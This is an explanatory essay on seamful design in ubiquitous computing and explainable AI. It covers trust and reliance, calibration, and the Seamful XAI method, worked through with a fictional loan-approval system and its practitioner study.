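# Seamful design and explainability in AI: showing users where a system fails

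## Seams, explanations, trust and reliance

In seamful design, designers deliberately show users some of a system's limits and weak points so that users can work around them or make use of them. The more common ideal is seamless design, which hides a system's workings and limits so that users don't have to think about them. Seamful design comes from ubiquitous computing, the branch of computer science concerned with devices spread through everyday surroundings. In *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* (2003), Chalmers and MacColl questioned whether the parts of a system must always fit together without a visible join. Researchers have since applied seamful design to explainable AI (XAI), the methods that explain how or why an AI system produced an output.

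Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, introduce seamful design with a classic example, a map of the Wi-Fi coverage in a home. Without the map, a household can reasonably expect the signal to reach every room. If a video call freezes in the back bedroom, nobody knows whether to blame the laptop, the provider or the person at the other end. The map doesn't make the router work any better, but it shows that the back bedroom is a dead zone, so the household can take its calls in the kitchen.

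A *seam* is a mismatch between what designers assumed about a system and the conditions in which people use it. In the house example, the designers assumed even coverage, but the house has a thick wall. A *breakdown* is a failure in use that reveals a seam, such as the frozen call. The map is a seamful design. A seamless design might instead have the laptop switch silently to mobile data whenever the Wi-Fi drops, which works well until the data allowance runs out.

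The map also deliberately leaves out many details, such as the radio channel, the router's software and the neighbours' interference. *Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) treats concealing as part of the method and seamful design as a complement to seamless design. It bases the choice of what to show on whether it helps users act on a system's output, contest it, or adapt the system to their own purposes. In *Seamful Design for Location-Based Mobile Games*, Broll and Benford go a little further and write of exploiting technical limits, around which they built a trading game for mobile phones.

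In AI, the mismatch is often between the data used to train a model and the people it is used on. Ehsan and Riedl give the example of a system trained on data from North America and deployed in South Asia. Every output may look normal, so a user who does not know about the mismatch has no particular reason to check.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses "seam" in a second sense, for the perceivable boundaries between a system's parts. A chat interface hides one of these boundaries by presenting a reply as a single block, although the model produced it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, running again for each. *PatchLens* treats this as the same kind of mismatch, this time between the interface and the mechanism instead of between the model and its surroundings. That seems fair, but the two senses call for different evidence. Someone can learn a good deal about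 how a model generates text and still not know that it does badly on South Asian cases. The mismatch between the model and its surroundings is the one that matters for deciding when to rely on an output.

### What explainable AI offers

Explainable AI grew out of a different worry, that nobody could see how a model reached its outputs. One way to sort its methods is by the question each answers for the user. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, built a bank of such questions in nine categories and used it to interview 20 designers of AI products at IBM. In an example they borrow from earlier work, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation is that sneezing and headache contributed to the prediction. This is a *feature-level explanation*, a list of the inputs that weighed most in one output. Doctors at a clinic using such a model could also get several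 other kinds of information from it.

| Form | What the doctor sees | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-level explanation | Sneezing and headache weighed most | Why flu? |
| Example | Past patients with similar records, for whom the model also predicted flu | Why flu? What else looks like this? |
| Counterfactual | Without the headache, the output would have been a cold | Why not a cold? What would have changed the result? |
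| What-if tool | The doctor edits the record and watches the output | What if the patient had a fever? |
| Confidence score | Flu, 70% | How sure is this output? |
| Global explanation | A few rules that approximate the whole model | How does it work in general? |

All but the last of these are *local*, meaning they concern one patient. The categories in the table are less distinct than they look. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, class counterfactuals as "how-to" explanations and note that designers commonly use feature importance for "why not" as well as "why", whereas Liao and colleagues match feature importance for a single prediction to "why" alone. Mohseni and colleagues also note that many explanations come from a separate algorithm that approximates the model from outside, so it is somewhat uncertain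 how faithful the explanation is to the model.

Unlike the others, the confidence score gives no reason for the output, so it would not count as explainable AI if the term is limited to the reasons behind a model's decisions. Liao and colleagues use a broader definition, which includes information about a model's training data and performance. However, their performance category covers how accurate the model is overall, rather than how sure a doctor can be about a particular patient.

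These explanations don't necessarily expose a seam. Suppose the clinic's model was trained on data from adults, and a parent brings in a four-year-old. The feature-level explanation is still sneezing and headache, and the counterfactual is still about the headache. The feature-level explanation may even be an accurate account of what the model did. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues argue that users also need to know why the system could not take something into account. This is easy to confuse with the "why not" question in the table. "Why not a cold?" can be answered from the weights the model gives to symptoms, but those weights can't explain why it did not allow for the patient's age, because the reason lies in how somebody assembled the training data.

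Designers who want to show a limit have a few forms to choose from, and these differ in how precisely they point:

- An *uncertainty cue* is a word, number or highlight that indicates how likely a particular output is to be wrong. A confidence score is one kind.
- A *behaviour description* is a statement of how well a model does on a named group of cases, for instance that it is right for seven in ten children.
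- A *risk disclosure* is a warning about a system's failings in general, with no tie to any output. The line under a chat window about possible mistakes is the familiar example.

### Trust and reliance

People usually say that seams and explanations should change the user's trust, but they use the word for both an attitude and the behaviour that results from it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on how people come to depend on machines and found that earlier writers had used "trust" for an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and even the resulting behaviour. It defines *trust* as the user's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. *Reliance* is what the user then does with the system's output.

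Lee and See had a practical reason for separating trust from reliance. They use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so other factors can affect whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as a doctor with a full waiting room might. Anyone who defines trust as behaviour will mistake the effects of workload or lack of time for changes in trust.

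Trust and reliance also need different measures. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and reliance by recording whether people accept or override an output. A warning may lower the questionnaire scores without changing any decisions.

*Over-reliance* is accepting an output that is wrong. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Ehsan and Riedl had ChatGPT summarise one of their own papers. The summary was coherent, but ChatGPT had made up the authors' names and added a third part to the paper's two-part framework, which Ehsan himself nearly missed. A student who handed in that summary unchanged would be over-relying on ChatGPT.

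*Under-reliance* means rejecting a correct output. Lee and See give the example of paper mills where some operators refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting a system's right outputs and rejecting its wrong ones, case by case. A doctor relies appropriately if she correctly accepts a model's diagnosis of flu for one patient, then correctly overrides it for the next because she recognises whooping cough. Raees and Papangelis stress that this requires telling right outputs from wrong ones. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will get good results but is only complying with it. If the doctor had already decided on flu before she saw the model's output, her agreement shows very little about whether she relied on it, so most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked participants for their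 own judgement first.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand, not just on average. Suppose the clinic's model assesses 80 adults and 20 children, and is right for 76 of the adults and 14 of the children. A doctor who expects it to be right 90% of the time is correct about the average. But the model is right for 95% of the adults and only 70% of the children, so she trusts it considerably more than she should when the patient is a child.

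The doctor's trust lacks what Lee and See call *resolution* and *specificity*. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions of a system, or to particular moments, instead of to the whole system over the long run. A behaviour description about children would give her trust some of both.

It would still not give her appropriate reliance. She now knows that about six of the 20 children's results are wrong, but not which six. If she accepts all 20, she over-relies about six times, and if she rejects them all, she under-relies about 14 times. To do better, she needs something that helps her tell which results are wrong, such as her own examination, a laboratory test, or a reliable uncertainty cue.

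### Two things called calibration

*Model calibration* is agreement between a model's confidence scores and how often it is right. If the clinic's model gives 70% confidence for a thousand patients and about 700 of those outputs are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Engineers can check this without involving users. Calibrated trust, by contrast, concerns a person's attitude to a system, and either can exist without the other.

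Users can easily misjudge how much to trust a well-calibrated model. The doctor may treat any figure above 50% as a yes, so 70% and 99% lead her to the same decision. Or a designer may have removed the number to keep the screen clean, so she sees only the word "flu". Users can also learn to correct for a badly calibrated model. If a model shows 99% for every patient but is right for eight in ten, a doctor with long experience of it may have learned to read 99% as "probably".

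Good model calibration is also less useful than it seems. If the model in the example above showed 90% for each of its 100 patients, its confidence would perfectly match its accuracy over the group, but the scores would not help users find the ten errors. A calibration check also applies only to the kind of patients it included. Scores that developers verified on adults may mean something quite different for a four-year-old, in which case the confidence score has a seam of its own.

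### The claim to test

Ehsan and Riedl hold that designers can use seams strategically to calibrate users' reliance on an AI system. A testable version of this claim is that people who can see a system's limits are better at accepting its right outputs and rejecting its wrong ones than people who cannot. A fall in over-reliance would not be enough to establish this, because a warning so alarming that the doctor ignored the model altogether would eliminate over-reliance but also cause the doctor to disregard 90 correct outputs. The claim could also fail if users ignored the limits they were shown, or if they took the designer's candour as another reason to trust the system.

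Several kinds of evidence can help show whether telling users about a system's limits changes what they do. Theory can establish when knowing a limit could change a decision and how much that change would be worth. Design studies, in which practitioners and users look for seams and decide which to show, can establish that people are able to find seams and think them useful, but that is evidence of their attitudes rather than their behavior. Controlled experiments are the most direct test because they compare what people do with and without the information. However, in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, often doing tasks outside their own expertise. Before any users are involved, tests on models can establish whether a system's confidence scores and warnings are related to its actual errors. Only observation of real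 use can show whether busy people look at the information.

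## Where the argument for visible seams came from

### The invisible tool

The case for seamless design is strong. Mark Weiser, who set out the programme of ubiquitous computing at the Xerox PARC research centre in California, wrote in 1994 that "a good tool is an invisible tool", meaning that it leaves people's attention on what they are doing. Chalmers and MacColl illustrate this with a carpenter, who need not keep thinking about the hammer, and with Weiser's own example of electricity. A car may contain 20 or 30 electric motors, and the driver can ignore them all.

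Hiding how a system works also spares users effort. Users who are shown a limit have to deal with it themselves, and they often do so less well than the system would. For example, as a phone moves across a city, the network passes it from one *cell* (the area a mast covers) to the next. If callers had to manage these handovers themselves in the middle of a conversation, they would do it late and badly. So a defender of seamless design can accept that every system has limits and still hold that engineers should deal with as many as possible out of sight.

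Reeves, Pridmore and colleagues, in *The Spatial Character of Sensor Technology*, describe a case where hiding seams seems better than showing them. In Savannah, an educational game, teenagers carrying GPS devices played lions on a playing field that the software had divided into invisible regions. To bring down large prey, several lions had to attack from inside the same region. Players tended to stop as soon as they reached a boundary, so when others gathered round them, half the group stood inside the region and half outside. The analysis of the game recommended that the software quietly stretch a region around any group that attacked together, whereas a seamful design might have shown the boundaries on the screen. The recommendation seems sensible, since the players were there to learn about lions, and knowing exactly where a boundary lay would not have helped with that.

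KidsRoom, an interactive story that MIT's Media Lab staged in a furnished room, went further in the same direction. Projected characters coaxed the children onto a particular rug or the bed, where the cameras could detect them. The children could follow the whole story without learning where the cameras did and did not work.

### Weiser's objection

Weiser thought seamlessness was a misleading goal. In talks in 1994 and 1995, which Chalmers and MacColl summarise, he objected that making things seamless amounts to making everything the same, and he asked for systems with "beautiful seams". One of his examples was integrating a paint tool with a text editor. The easy way is to reduce both to the features they share, or to make one primary and strip down the other until it fits. Weiser wanted each to keep its own strengths, so that someone could paint a few letters with a brush, use the text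 editor to search for and replace some of them, and then wash colour over the result.

This is compatible with Weiser's idea of the invisible tool, because the person at the screen is still thinking about the page even though the differences between the two programs are visible, just as the hammer is visible to the carpenter. Weiser's invisibility concerns where people direct their attention, but Chalmers and MacColl quote IBM and others who had turned it into a requirement that components fit together without a join.

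Neither the paint tool nor the editor in Weiser's example is failing at anything, so the example is also not yet an argument for showing people where a system fails. Chalmers and MacColl take that further step. Weiser had wanted to let each tool "be itself", and they suggest this means accepting its weaknesses, including coarse sensors and dropped connections, along with its strengths. Their reason is largely practical. No project has unlimited money for better sensors, so some seams will show whatever designers do, and they may as well make those seams useful.

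Chalmers and MacColl's main example is the mobile phone, which displays signal strength as a row of bars but hides the handover between cells. Callers can do something about a weak signal, but most have no use for the name of the current cell. Some phones could also display the cell, and one of the two authors had turned this on. Someone who knows the local cells might walk a little way to force a handover to a stronger one. Because the same seam is useful to a few people and clutter for most, they describe seamless and seamful design as the ends of a continuum and don't claim that either is always better.

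### The museum map

Chalmers and MacColl had to deal with a seam in their own project's system. The system was built for the Mackintosh Interpretation Centre, an exhibition in Glasgow, and let three people visit together although only one was there. One walked round the room with a handheld computer, another moved through a 3D model of it, and the third browsed web pages alongside a map. All three could talk to each other and see where the others were.

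An ultrasonic system located the visitor in the room. In tests, its error was within 0.52 metres half of the time and within 1.83 metres 95% of the time. Some of the error came from the room's partial wall, roofed displays and surfaces that reflected sound. The other two visitors' positions were exact because they existed only on a computer. The software drew all three visitors as exact points, and the one in the room sometimes appeared to jump by up to two metres.

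Chalmers and MacColl call this "excessively seamless", and it is the mistake Weiser described. The team had made the sensed position conform to the precise position of a figure in a 3D model. Chalmers and MacColl suggest that a patch or a probability distribution might have been more useful. A patch 1.83 metres in radius could well cover more than one exhibit, so a web visitor who saw it would know to ask which one the other person was looking at. The team did not test whether a patch would work better than a point.

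In the trial, people settled much of the confusion about the point by talking. One wall of the exhibition presented an artist's life in a long row of panels, and the visitor in the room could see all of it while the others saw one year at a time. Neither the sensing nor the maps were precise enough to show a single panel, so the visitors repeated the year to each other far more than people in a museum normally would. One man in the 3D model made his figure run back and forth so that the others could spot him on their small maps.

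People can evidently adapt to a limit once they notice it. These visitors found the seam without any help, so it remains unclear whether designers need to reveal it. The seam was easy to find because the marker jumped visibly and the person it represented was on the line to correct it.

### Four ways to present an uncertain output

The later argument for visible seams grew from *Seamful ubiquity*, a 2002 workshop paper by MacColl, Chalmers and colleagues. The paper lists four policies for presenting something uncertain, which their colleague Steve Benford had suggested. The policies were meant for sensors, but they apply fairly easily to a model's output. Suppose the clinic's flu model, which is right for 14 out of 20 children, outputs flu for a four-year-old.

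| Policy | Rule | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Show only what is known to be correct | No diagnosis, because the model is wrong too often for children |
| Optimistic | Show everything as if it were correct | "Flu" |
| Cautious | Present the uncertainty explicitly | "Flu. This model is right for about seven in ten children" |
| Opportunistic | Exploit the uncertainty | "Possible flu. Listen to the chest and enter your own diagnosis to see more" |

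The museum map followed the optimistic policy, as does any screen that shows only an answer. Under that policy, wrong diagnoses look just like right ones. The pessimistic policy removes both, and taken literally it would also remove the adults' results, since nobody knows in advance that a particular prediction is correct. In practice, somebody has to decide how much error is tolerable, and the doctor never learns that they made this decision for her.

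Cautious presentation keeps the information and leaves the decision to the doctor, but it depends on somebody measuring the uncertainty first, so it does little about limits nobody has noticed. The museum team could test its sensors and find out how far off they were. The clinic has its figure of seven in ten only if somebody tested the model on children whose illnesses doctors had confirmed in another way. If nobody has noticed that the model is unreliable for children, the designers cannot be cautious about them, and the screen shows "Flu" by default.

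The opportunistic policy is the least well defined of the four. Chalmers and MacColl were considering "discordant" displays, a term they take from the designer Bill Gaver for displays that deliberately make people pause or reflect. In the clinic, the doubt about children becomes a reason for the doctor to examine the patient first. She spends extra time with all 20 children to catch some of the six errors, and she might reasonably resent that on a busy day.

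### Appropriation

Users also exploit uncertainty for themselves. *Appropriation* means using a system in ways its designers did not intend or imagine. Chalmers and MacColl mention people who blame a bad signal to get out of a phone call, sometimes when the signal is fine, and others who walk through city streets with a GPS receiver so that their track draws an elephant on the map. These examples illustrate a point that Dix (2007) makes about design in general. Each office, home or train is a different environment, and designers cannot expect to understand them all or to meet every need that arises there, so some of the fitting has to happen after they release the system.

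As evidence that this matters, Chalmers and MacColl cite a comparison that Harrison and Dourish published in 1996. Xerox and Bellcore, an American telecommunications research company, had each linked rooms by video. Bellcore used expensive equipment to imitate face-to-face presence and reported disappointing results. Xerox used cheap, visible hardware that people could move about, and its users thought the system was "wonderful". Harrison and Dourish credit the difference to the freedom Xerox's users had to adapt the system and make it their own. They may be right, but there were only two sites and they will have differed in many other ways, so it is hard to be sure that visible hardware was the cause.

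Appropriation also helps designers decide which seams to reveal and how. MacColl and colleagues want the underlying mechanisms to be overt, robust, flexible, simple and manipulable. The other qualities depend on overtness, because people can hardly adapt a mechanism they cannot see, but the mechanism should also be able to fade to the edge of attention. A confidence score only partly meets this standard. The doctor can see that the model gives flu 70%, but she cannot tell it that the patient is four, or change what it does with that fact.

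Chalmers and MacColl add that users should get feedback on, and control over, any component they find useful, even if engineers would not normally count it as part of the interface. They do not think designers can predict which components these will be, so they propose field studies and logs of which components people use. They concede that these methods may produce recommendations without explaining why the recommendations work.

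The same authors say that supporting appropriation may be a bad choice where people need consistent interaction for legal, medical or educational reasons. Wrong AI outputs do some of the most damage in these fields. A hospital might reasonably want every doctor to use the flu model in the same way. That is no reason to hide the model's weakness with children, but the hospital would have to justify showing it on the grounds that it improves diagnoses, not that it lets people improvise.

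### Seams in games

Researchers could try these ideas out in games at little risk. In the example that Reeves and colleagues treat as canonical, players carried handheld computers around a city and collected virtual coins, which they could upload only where there was Wi-Fi. The devices mapped the patchy coverage as people played, and players learned where to take their coins. A lost connection is a breakdown in most applications, but here it was part of the game. Broll and Benford's trading game used the limits of mobile phones in the same way.

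Can You See Me Now?, a game that ran in Sheffield in 2001, produced better data, although its designers had not built it around seams. Three professional performers ran through the streets with GPS receivers, chasing members of the public who moved around an online map of the same streets. To catch someone, a runner had to get within a few metres of that player's position on the map. The estimated GPS error averaged 12.4 metres and reached 106 metres, and it was worst in narrow streets. The runners struggled on the first day, but by the second they had learned where the signal was good and waited for players to enter open spaces before chasing them. Some also hid where buildings blocked the satellites, so that players could not see them coming.

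Chalmers and MacColl report that this changed the balance of the game significantly, though they give no catch rates for the two days. They also found that the online players did not account for GPS error. The best of the 214 players lasted 50 minutes and the worst 13 seconds, while the runners were active for most of six and a half hours and could compare notes by walkie-talkie. Nobody had given the runners a map of GPS accuracy, so they learned the seam by encountering it repeatedly and seeing the result each time. This supports the value of experience at least as much as it supports seamful design.

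Professionals do something similar outside games. *Seamful Spaces* draws on six years of fieldwork with two scientific teams whose members worked in different places. It describes people working creatively across the seams between mismatched infrastructures.

Still, the games had an advantage that most systems lack. Their designers wrote the rules, so they could make a gap in coverage part of the fun, but a clinic cannot make a misdiagnosis useful by changing the rules. Neither the games nor the museum trial compared how often people made the right decision with and without being able to see a seam. They show that people can make use of a limit they know about, but not that seeing an AI system's limits would help its users make better decisions.

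### Revealing and concealing together

Savannah and the coin game conflict only if a designer has to make everything seamful or everything seamless. Inman and Ribes, who traced the debate through the research literature in 2019, treat the two approaches as complements. Hengesbach (2022) quotes their account of what Weiser was calling for, which includes the "strategic revelation of complexity, error, or backgrounded tasks". The word "strategic" implies that designers will leave other things in the background.

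Even the most seamful design hides most of the system. Signal bars, for example, reduce a radio measurement to a few levels. An interface that hid nothing would consist of circuit diagrams and source code, and nobody could use it to make a call. Transparency alone is therefore a weak reason to display something. A caller who sees one bar can move or ring back later, but it is less obvious what a patient should do when told that a hospital's model has 40 layers.

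This way of thinking also raises the often overlooked question of who should see the seam. Reeves and colleagues suggest that designers might hide a system's structure from young children while giving the adult in charge a fuller understanding of it. A hospital could similarly tell its doctors about the flu model's record with children and leave it off the patient's printout. Reeves and colleagues admit, though, that their spectrum from revealed to hidden gives designers no guidance on when to use which end. The view that the two are complements is hard to disagree with, but it also leaves designers to choose case by case.

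### Signal bars and AI errors

Signal bars are probably the most persuasive example in this literature, so much of the case for seamful AI depends on how closely an AI error resembles a weak signal. A phone measures signal strength directly. Its owner can check the reading within seconds by listening for whether the other person's voice breaks up, and can often fix the problem by walking to a window. After a few weeks, they know what call quality to expect from two bars in their own kitchen.

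The doctor with the flu model is much worse off than the runners in Sheffield, because no sensor measures whether a diagnosis is wrong. The nearest equivalent is the confidence score, but that usually comes from the same model as the diagnosis, so a gap in the training data can distort both. She may find out days later whether the child had flu, or never, if the child gets better. The runners learned which streets to avoid, but without that feedback she can't learn how often a diagnosis with 70% confidence is right.

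Reeves and colleagues observed the difference between visible and invisible failures in a single tent. At a county show in 2004, a storyteller led groups of children, aged roughly 5 to 11, on an imaginary trip into space. The children shone torches at pictures on a wall, and a camera tracked the beams and set off sounds. When someone blocked a torch, its beam disappeared from the wall and everyone could see why. Once, a boy leaned into the beam and cut off the countdown to blast-off. A helper waved him back, and the sound restarted within about a second.

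Blocking the camera left no such trace. When one girl's torch failed to start the countdown, the storyteller told her to go closer, and she went so close that she stood between the camera and the picture. They got the sound to play only by trial and error, with the girl stepping back a little at a time. Camera failures were more common than torch failures and harder to fix.

A wrong diagnosis is more like the blocked camera than the blocked torch, but in one respect it is worse. The blocked camera produced silence, whereas an AI error can look like a correct answer. ChatGPT's summary of Ehsan and Riedl's paper contained made-up names but read like a good summary. The analogy with signal bars holds only to the extent that users can check the output. A programmer who runs a model's code and gets an error message can tell something is wrong, much like a caller on a bad line, but someone who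 asks for a translation into a language they cannot read has no way to judge the result.

The comparison with AI works better for the coverage map than for the signal bars. The map only records where things went wrong before, so it does not have to detect a problem as it happens. A behaviour description similarly records where a model has gone wrong. A clinic could compile one from past patients, provided that it later confirmed their illnesses and had seen enough four-year-olds.

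The team in the tent did something like this by hand. They stuck a strip of tape to the floor to mark how close the children could come to the wall without blocking the camera. The tape made an invisible limit visible, so the storyteller could plan around it, but this worked only because the team already knew where the camera was pointing. They had also set the distance for a child of average height, so a tall child could stand behind the tape and still block the camera.

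## How seamful design was carried over to AI

Developers of AI systems often can't mark a limit in advance the way the team in the tent did with tape, because some limits appear only after release. Ehsan and colleagues devised Seamful XAI to help developers anticipate these limits and decide which to show users. They developed their main example, a refused loan, with six loan officers who had worked with automated lending software.

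### The refused loan

Nadia is a senior loan officer whose bank uses an AI system called Loandao to help decide on loan applications. Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers, applies for a loan, and Loandao rejects him. Nadia knows he has a good record, so she reads the feature-level explanation but finds nothing in it that makes her question the result.

Loandao's last update was in 2020, when an applicant could have no more than three active loans. The limit rose to five in 2021. Ahmed has four, which the current rules allow, but Loandao rejected him because of it.

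The explanation could look sound if it listed Ahmed's four active loans as the factor that weighed most. It would accurately describe what Loandao did, and it would give a sensible reason to refuse somebody, because a person with several debts may struggle to repay another. Nadia can't tell from the list that the fourth loan mattered only because it crossed a limit that no longer exists. As with the four-year-old at the clinic, the reason the system could not take something into account lies outside the model. Nobody has updated Loandao since the rule changed, and Nadia would have to check the bank's maintenance records to find that out.

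A counterfactual might get Nadia closer. If the screen showed her that Loandao would have accepted Ahmed with three active loans, she might recognise three as the old limit. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, proposed "seamful explanations", which reveal what helps people understand a system and conceal what distracts them. Its example is an interactive counterfactual that prompts the user with what-if scenarios. An ordinary explanation method can sometimes expose a seam, but here it would work only if Nadia thought to compare the counterfactual with the current rule.

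Because Nadia knows about the old limit, she knows that the rejection is poor evidence against Ahmed. This gives her grounds to ask for a manual underwriting review, in which a person assesses the application. She still can't conclude that Ahmed should get the loan, because his income may turn out to be too low.

Ehsan and colleagues hold that a seam can lie in the training data, the bank's policies or the habits of its staff. Not every error comes from a seam, however. A lending model can wrongly predict that an applicant will repay because the applicant resembles thousands of reliable borrowers, even if all of its designers' assumptions hold. Looking for seams will not help Nadia with such errors.

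### Looking for seams before release

The museum team and the runners in Sheffield came across seams while using the system. In Seamful XAI, people look for seams beforehand, following three steps that Ehsan and colleagues refined in focus groups with 11 practitioners and researchers and then in four pilot studies.

In the first step, a group of developers, designers and possibly users asks what could go wrong. They are supposed to imagine a variety of users instead of one ideal user, so the loan scenario includes two officers besides Nadia. Nadia suspects that something is wrong because she knows Ahmed's history, but one of the others, a junior officer named Marco, might accept the rejection without a second look. The group could write down that Loandao rejects a good customer and the officer lets the rejection stand.

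The second step is to work back from the breakdown to the seams that could cause it. Ehsan and colleagues have the group ask what they could do to make the breakdown happen. The idea comes from Anticipatory Failure Determination, an engineering technique that treats failure as the goal and has been useful in fields such as nuclear engineering. With Loandao, the developers could easily cause the breakdown by building a limit on active loans into the system and not updating it when the rules change.

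The group then goes through six stages of the system's life, looking for other ways to cause the same breakdown. It writes each seam as a difference between what the designers expected and what might happen. For Loandao, the result could look like this.

| Stage | Expectation | Possible reality |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and creation | Past borrowers resemble future applicants | The records contain few self-employed people |
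| Model training | The model weighs the whole application | It relies too heavily on the credit score |
| Model testing | The test cases cover what officers will see | No test case has more than three active loans |
| Data inputs in deployment | Credit bureaus agree about an applicant | Their reports conflict |
| Use of outputs | Officers treat the result as advice | Junior officers treat it as the decision |
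| Updates and maintenance | The system follows current lending rules | It follows the rules of 2020 |

The last row is the seam in Ahmed's case. Participants in the study suggested the seams about credit scores and conflicting reports, and the other rows are illustrations. The rows on testing and maintenance show how one rule change can produce seams at more than one stage. Developers working in 2020 had no obvious reason to test the system on applicants with four loans, because the rules did not allow that many.

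### Choosing what to show

In the third step, the group decides which seams to show and which to hide. It can show a seam that serves at least one of three goals, which together make up what Ehsan and colleagues mean by user agency.

*Actionability* means that the information helps the user take informed action on the system's recommendation. Nadia, for example, can send Ahmed's application for manual review. *Contestability* means that the information lets the user justify rejecting that recommendation. If Nadia's manager asks why she went against Loandao, she can cite the 2021 rule.

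The third goal is *appropriation* of the system's output. Nadia might enter three active loans instead of four to see how Loandao assesses the rest of the application. A loan officer in the study similarly suggested that if hiding applicants' race from the system had made its decisions worse, officers could adjust the inputs to get fairer ones. A bank would have good reason to worry about staff entering false figures, so appropriation probably needs a separate test mode.

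The group places the seams it has chosen on a *Reflection Card*, which can appear in the system's interface, and tags each one with the goals it serves. The records with few self-employed borrowers would probably stay off Nadia's card, because she can do nothing about them and they have no bearing on Ahmed if he has a salary. The conflicting credit reports could go on it, since she can ask a customer to have a mistake corrected. For the outdated limit, the card might read:

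> **Active loans**
>
> Expectation: Loandao applies the current limit on active loans.
>
> Reality: Loandao applies the 2020 limit of three. Since 2021 the limit has been five.
>
> If Loandao rejects an applicant with four or five active loans, you can request a manual underwriting review.
>
> Goals: actionability, contestability

This is much more useful than a general warning that Loandao makes mistakes. It shows Nadia which applications to check and why, and she can ignore it for applicants with three loans or fewer.

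However, nobody could have written this card in 2020. At most, the developers could have anticipated then that Loandao might fall behind changes in the rules, and one of the loan officers in the study wrote a similarly general seam. Such a warning applies to every application, so it is close to a risk disclosure, and Nadia might soon stop reading it. To write the more specific card, somebody has to notice the new rule and realise that it affects Loandao. Ehsan and colleagues recommend repeating the process after release, perhaps every quarter, but even then the card could be almost three months late.

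One could also object that if the bank knows enough to write the card, it could instead update Loandao or automatically send every rejected applicant with four or five loans to a human reviewer. Ahmed would be better off with automatic review, because it would work even if Marco handled his application. Ehsan and colleagues agree that developers should fix the seams they can. They would use the rest to help users make decisions, for example when regulation prevents a quick update to the model.

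That is a reasonable division of labour, but it makes the outdated limit a slightly awkward example, since a simple rule could catch every affected case. The argument for showing a seam seems stronger when the right response depends on something only the user can find out. For instance, when two credit reports conflict, Loandao cannot determine which is right, but Nadia can ask Ahmed.

### What 43 people made of the method

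Ehsan and colleagues tried the process with 43 people, one at a time, over video calls and a shared online whiteboard. Five were loan officers, the intended users of a system like Loandao. The others were mostly AI researchers, data scientists, product managers, designers and specialists in AI ethics. Only one participant knew anything about seamful design beforehand.

Sessions lasted 65 minutes on average. Participants first learned about the loan scenario and the idea of a seam, and watched the researchers work through an example. They then went through the three steps with a facilitator. Finally, they tried to apply the method to a product from their own field and discussed how well it had worked.

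Participants came up with 85 seams, about two each, and chose 47 of them for display. Of these 47, 35 came from the three deployment stages: data inputs, use of outputs, and updates and maintenance. Use of outputs was the most common stage, with 23. The most common breakdown, chosen by 17 participants, was over-reliance on AI, together with automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine) and the loss of skills.

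These counts are less informative than they look. The researchers devoted three of the whiteboard's six stages to deployment because they already believed that most seams appear there. Participants put 74% of the displayed seams in those stages, but an even spread would have put about half there. The researchers also supplied four sample breakdowns that participants could use unchanged. The results fall under four breakdowns too, so many participants may simply have picked over-reliance from the list.

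Every participant found an example in their own field. One described software that set air fares using data from before the Covid-19 pandemic. The participant thought travel agents who knew this would neither trust its prices blindly nor dismiss them altogether. Others discussed a radiotherapy planning system trained on North American data. Doctors in South Asia commonly give fewer, larger doses because machines break down and the power fails, so a doctor there who knew where the data came from could justify departing from the system's plan.

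A third example came from a project to allocate international aid. The designers removed race from the data and expected this to make the algorithm fair, but it still discriminated through ZIP codes. The participant who described the project thought that knowing the ZIP codes leaked information about race would have explained the bias.

The examples suggest that the idea of a seam is easy to learn and applies well beyond lending. They are weaker evidence that the method helps people *anticipate* seams, because participants mostly drew on past projects, and a failed assumption is much easier to identify once you know how the project went wrong. A better test would have teams list the seams of a system before its release, then check the lists against the failures users reported over the following year.

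Ehsan and colleagues call their findings formative rather than evaluative, because the study was meant to develop the method, not to establish whether it works. Participants were positive about how seams affect explainability and user agency in the closing interview, but this is not surprising, since the introductory video had told them why seams can improve both. The study also had no comparison group using ordinary brainstorming or an existing checklist, so it can't show how many of the 85 seams people would have found without the method.

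No one could check whether those seams were real, because Loandao is fictional. On a card for a real system, a mistaken seam could do harm. If Nadia read that Loandao relied too heavily on credit scores when it didn't, she might start approving people it had rightly rejected.

The study's main limitation is that it did not compare loan decisions made with and without a Reflection Card. Participants expected that knowing about blind spots would help users judge when to rely on the system. The loan officers' opinion carries some weight because they do this work, but there were only five of them, and they were predicting what people would do. When Ehsan and Riedl later summarised the study, they described all 43 participants as "real-world AI users" and wrote that revealing blind spots can calibrate reliance. A reader could easily mistake this for a measured effect on users.

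### Incentives, wording and impact

Participants also pointed out several practical problems, including that teams within a company have different incentives. A product team that wants to launch on time may prefer to hide a seam that an ethics team wants to reveal. Participants suggested that teams agree on their goals before they start, which might prevent some arguments but leaves the company to decide what users find out about its product.

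The method offers little protection here. When too many seams qualify for the card, Ehsan and colleagues suggest ranking them by the number of goals they serve, and allow a further ranking by how well each seam fits the organisation's business goals or values. A seam that makes customers doubt the product could easily rank low on business goals, however useful it would be to Nadia.

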